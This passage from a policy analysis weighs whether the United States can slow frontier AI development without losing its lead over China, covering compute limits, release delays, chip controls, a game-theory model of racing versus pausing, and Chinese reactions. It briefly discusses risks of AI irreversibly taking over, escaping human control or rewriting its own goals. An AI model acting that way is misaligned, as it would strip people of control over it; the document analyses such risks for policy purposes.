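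The United States could reduce this copying by restricting who may use its models, though it would lose some sales. Even then, a finite lead would run out during an indefinite halt. Supporters of a halt accept this. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

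Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Amodei (2026) disagrees, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much safety research remains, since a year would be plenty for problems that need a year's work but far from a complete solution for problems that need ten.

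To illustrate how much a domestic slowdown might achieve, AI Futures Project supposes a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over if development runs at full speed, and about a 40% chance under strict limits on risk that still keep the United States ahead of China. The group is highly uncertain about these figures. If they were right, a unilateral slowdown would be well worth doing, but the remaining danger would still be enormous.

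The plan to restart in time also depends on seeing China's progress. The measured lag of seven months is based on models that Chinese firms have released. If those firms began to keep their best models secret, as American firms sometimes do, the United States might not learn that it was losing its lead until it had already lost it.

### Limits on compute and on AI help

A limit on research compute costs less than its size suggests, because each further improvement in AI takes several times more compute. On the Institute for Progress (IFP) figures from the previous section, a doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half of their research compute, they would eventually lose 3.25 months of the lead that compute gives them. The result depends a great deal on how large the American advantage is to begin with:

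| Share of usual research compute kept | US lead if it starts with 16 times China's compute | With 10 times | With 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.0 months | 10.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 7.5 months | 4.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 4.3 months | 1.0 month |
| A tenth | 2.2 months | None | China leads by 3.3 months |

These figures leave out what China learns from American models. If that halves the lead, as IFP estimates, American companies that started with 16 times China's compute and then gave up half of their own would end up about five months ahead instead of six and a half. The loss would also be gradual, because the companies would keep the models they already had. This supports ChinaTalk's view that such limits would noticeably reduce the lead but not eliminate it, as long as the cut is moderate or the starting advantage is large.

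AI Futures Project proposes that companies cut the compute they spend on making models more capable to 5% of their total. At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute would. If companies normally spend half of their compute on capabilities, as Gan assumes, they would keep between a tenth and a fifth of their usual compute for capabilities. If they started with a sixteenfold compute advantage, their lead from compute would fall from 13 months to between two and five and a half months. If they started with a fivefold advantage, they would have no lead left.

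The safety requirement would also send some knowledge to China. To stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety research, AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company would then have little reason to cheat, because its competitors, some of them Chinese, would benefit too. The group would allow exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and would start with a requirement of only about 5%.

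Most safety laws under discussion in 2025 were far lighter than this. Alexander estimated that rules on testing, reporting and protecting whistleblowers would add 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of rules might add another 1%. A company that could have trained a model ten times the size of China's best would instead train one about 9.8 times the size. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would set the United States back about three days. The China argument is therefore very weak against rules of this kind. But Alexander's estimate does not support a halt, and he notes that most people who want a pause want other countries to join it.

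Limits on using AI for AI research slow that research only as much as AI was speeding it up. Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. AI Futures Project suggests that companies do this research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It expects this rule to slow progress a little at first and much more later, when AI does most of the research.

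The length of the wait matters because Chinese laboratories would not have to wait. Suppose the best Chinese model is nine months behind the best one inside an American laboratory. With a 90-day wait, Americans would do their research with AI that is about six months ahead of China's. If the wait were nine months, both sides would use equally good AI, and the Americans' remaining advantage would be their chips.

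A long wait would also let the public use new models before American laboratories could use them in research. AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because society would have time to prepare. But Chinese laboratories could then get access to an American model, directly or through a reseller, and use it for AI research months before its makers could. Companies could prevent this by not releasing the model until the wait was over.

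In Amodei's latest proposal, regulators would block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers this to caps on compute but doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Such a rule would not slow the United States until a company reached a threshold. From then on, it would work like a full halt, and China would have until the safety work was finished to catch up.

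### Waiting before release

If American laboratories hold finished models back, they can keep doing research at full speed. They lose time selling those models, and Chinese firms don't get to learn from them.

Suppose that American companies release models immediately, that Chinese models are seven months behind, and that the United States then requires American companies to wait six months before each release. If Chinese firms depend on released American models for their progress, they will also fall back by about six months, leaving them seven months behind the models on sale and 13 months behind the models inside American laboratories. If they don't need American models, they will be one month behind the models on sale and seven months behind those in the laboratories. The American research lead survives in both cases, and it almost doubles in the first.

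IFP expects China's own compute to keep it within about 13 months of the frontier, even without copying. Once Chinese firms were that far behind, a longer delay probably wouldn't set them back much further.

Whether this protects the American position depends on who uses the unreleased models. The government could use them for defence, but factories and hospitals wouldn't benefit. If Ding is right that widespread use matters more to economic power than invention, a long delay could hurt the United States even as its research lead grew. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors.

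The one recent example mostly concerns competition between American companies. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A rule that applied to every American company would remove much of that disadvantage. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a description of the White House's response to Mythos as a de facto system of advance approval, so the United States may already have the beginnings of such a rule.

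Delaying a model's release does not protect it from theft. An unreleased model is a more valuable target, and a delay keeps it in the laboratory for longer. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a major state's spies, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. AI Futures Project concludes that if China would steal a powerful model soon after its completion, the United States gains very little by racing to build one, and a slower company that fixed its security first might end up with the larger lead. That would be a good reason to slow down if security improved in the meantime, but a slowdown doesn't guarantee that it will.

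### Faster research and more Chinese chips

All these estimates assume that China's own research continues at about its present pace. AI that can do AI research could make them badly wrong. If a Chinese laboratory fully automated its programming during an American halt, its research could accelerate even without new American models to learn from, and the United States might have much less time than the year it expected.

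A halt is least risky for the American lead while AI contributes little to research. But AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most useful late in AI development, when the danger is greatest and capable AI can help with safety research. The group is confident that aggressive slowing makes sense once AI can replace all of a company's programmers, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner. If a lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage, a government would be most reluctant to risk the late slowdown that helps safety most.

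Automated researchers need chips to run, however, so the American advantage in compute would matter more at that stage. This is why most supporters of slowing down also want export controls. Alexander cites IFP's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce that to about twice as much. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fall from ten times to twice as much would shorten the American lead by seven and a half months, the same loss as giving up 80% of American research compute. Concern about China is therefore at least as strong a reason to oppose chip sales as to oppose a slowdown.

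A paper on AI leadership by Anthropic makes a similar argument using two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls on chips and copying give democracies a commanding lead. In the other, looser rules bring China close to the frontier. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its motives don't change the arithmetic. Controls may also become less effective over time. Alexander says China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, so a slowdown that seems to preserve the US lead in 2027 might not do so in 2035.

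In early December 2026, Congress was closer to tightening chip controls than to slowing American research. The Business Times reported that lawmakers were negotiating to add three export-control bills to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made a safety law more likely. Amodei was asking Congress to let the government halt development of dangerous models, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

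### When pausing serves a state's own interest

AEI's argument assumes that racing is in each country's interest whatever the other does. In a May 2026 preprint, Roussel and colleagues use game theory to dispute this. Two of the co-authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If one wins safely, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, where people lose control of the winning AI, both states get −C. If C is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A racing state is more likely to win than a pausing one, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state takes every precaution and never causes one.

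Suppose that the states are level, W is 1, and the technology is fairly predictable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races instead, its chance rises to 82%, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This comes to 0.57 when C is 1, so racing is better, and 0.45 when C is 2, so pausing is better. The gain from racing is the same in both cases, but the harm from the extra risk is twice as large when C is 2.

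Roussel and colleagues call the possible results four strategic worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Trust", each will pause if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races. Their formulas give these results for level states and for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy:

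| Cost of losing control (C) | States level | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A leading state would pause at a lower C because it would probably win anyway. Pausing also becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure how to build the technology. When the states are level, doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the C above which a state would pause alone from 8.9 to 2.2.

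A state that pauses in the model can still win. When the leader pauses and the follower races, the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, so the model's "pause" is careful research at a slower speed. The result that a frightened enough state should pause even if its rival doesn't therefore supports the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes much better than it supports a halt.

If we instead assume that a state that halts can never win, its rival wins for certain and still causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. The risk is the same as if both had raced, but the halted state has given up its own chance of success. Halting is then worth 0.75 less than racing for the leader in the table, however large C is. The risk of catastrophe is a reason to halt only if halting makes the rival slower or more careful. If having nobody to beat cut the rival's risk from 15% to 5%, the leader would do better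 to halt when C was above about 7.5.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are coming to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Part of this evidence is out of date. They count President Biden's order on AI safety as a sign of rising concern, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. A change in American opinion would not be enough, because the result depends on what China does in both the Trust and Subversion worlds.

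### How China has answered

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's September proposal. The Straits Times reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry wanted AI development to be open, inclusive and beneficial to all countries. The state-owned China Daily called the proposal self-serving and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

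Chinese commentators objected most to combining a slowdown with chip controls. In Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*, the technology analyst Xiang Ligang says that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argues that the companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and releasing models, and that they really wanted to keep control of the market.

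Chinese AI experts raised the same objection after Amodei's second essay. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, citing a South China Morning Post report of 3 December). Gao didn't think China should restrict AI because of one concern or another. Gong Ke, who directs an institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

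These reactions make it unlikely that China would quickly copy an American slowdown, as AI Futures Project hopes it would. They are weaker evidence about a halt without new chip controls, because no American leader has offered one. A Chinese government that believed the Americans had stopped might respond differently, but it would have the same trouble checking as Anthropic's critics have. The precedent is discouraging, because Moscow did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons when it did.

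China's officials and experts share some of the fears behind the proposals. On 14 September, the day of the China Daily editorial, China published an updated safety framework that described AI as showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better ones, and raised the question of whether the technology might escape human control. Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong session, warned that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross the limits set for it. Gong wanted companies to be required to report serious incidents.

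The two governments have also come closest to working together on incident reporting. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong said the governments would first have to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents to report. By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the notification system was unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the November summit in Shenzhen.
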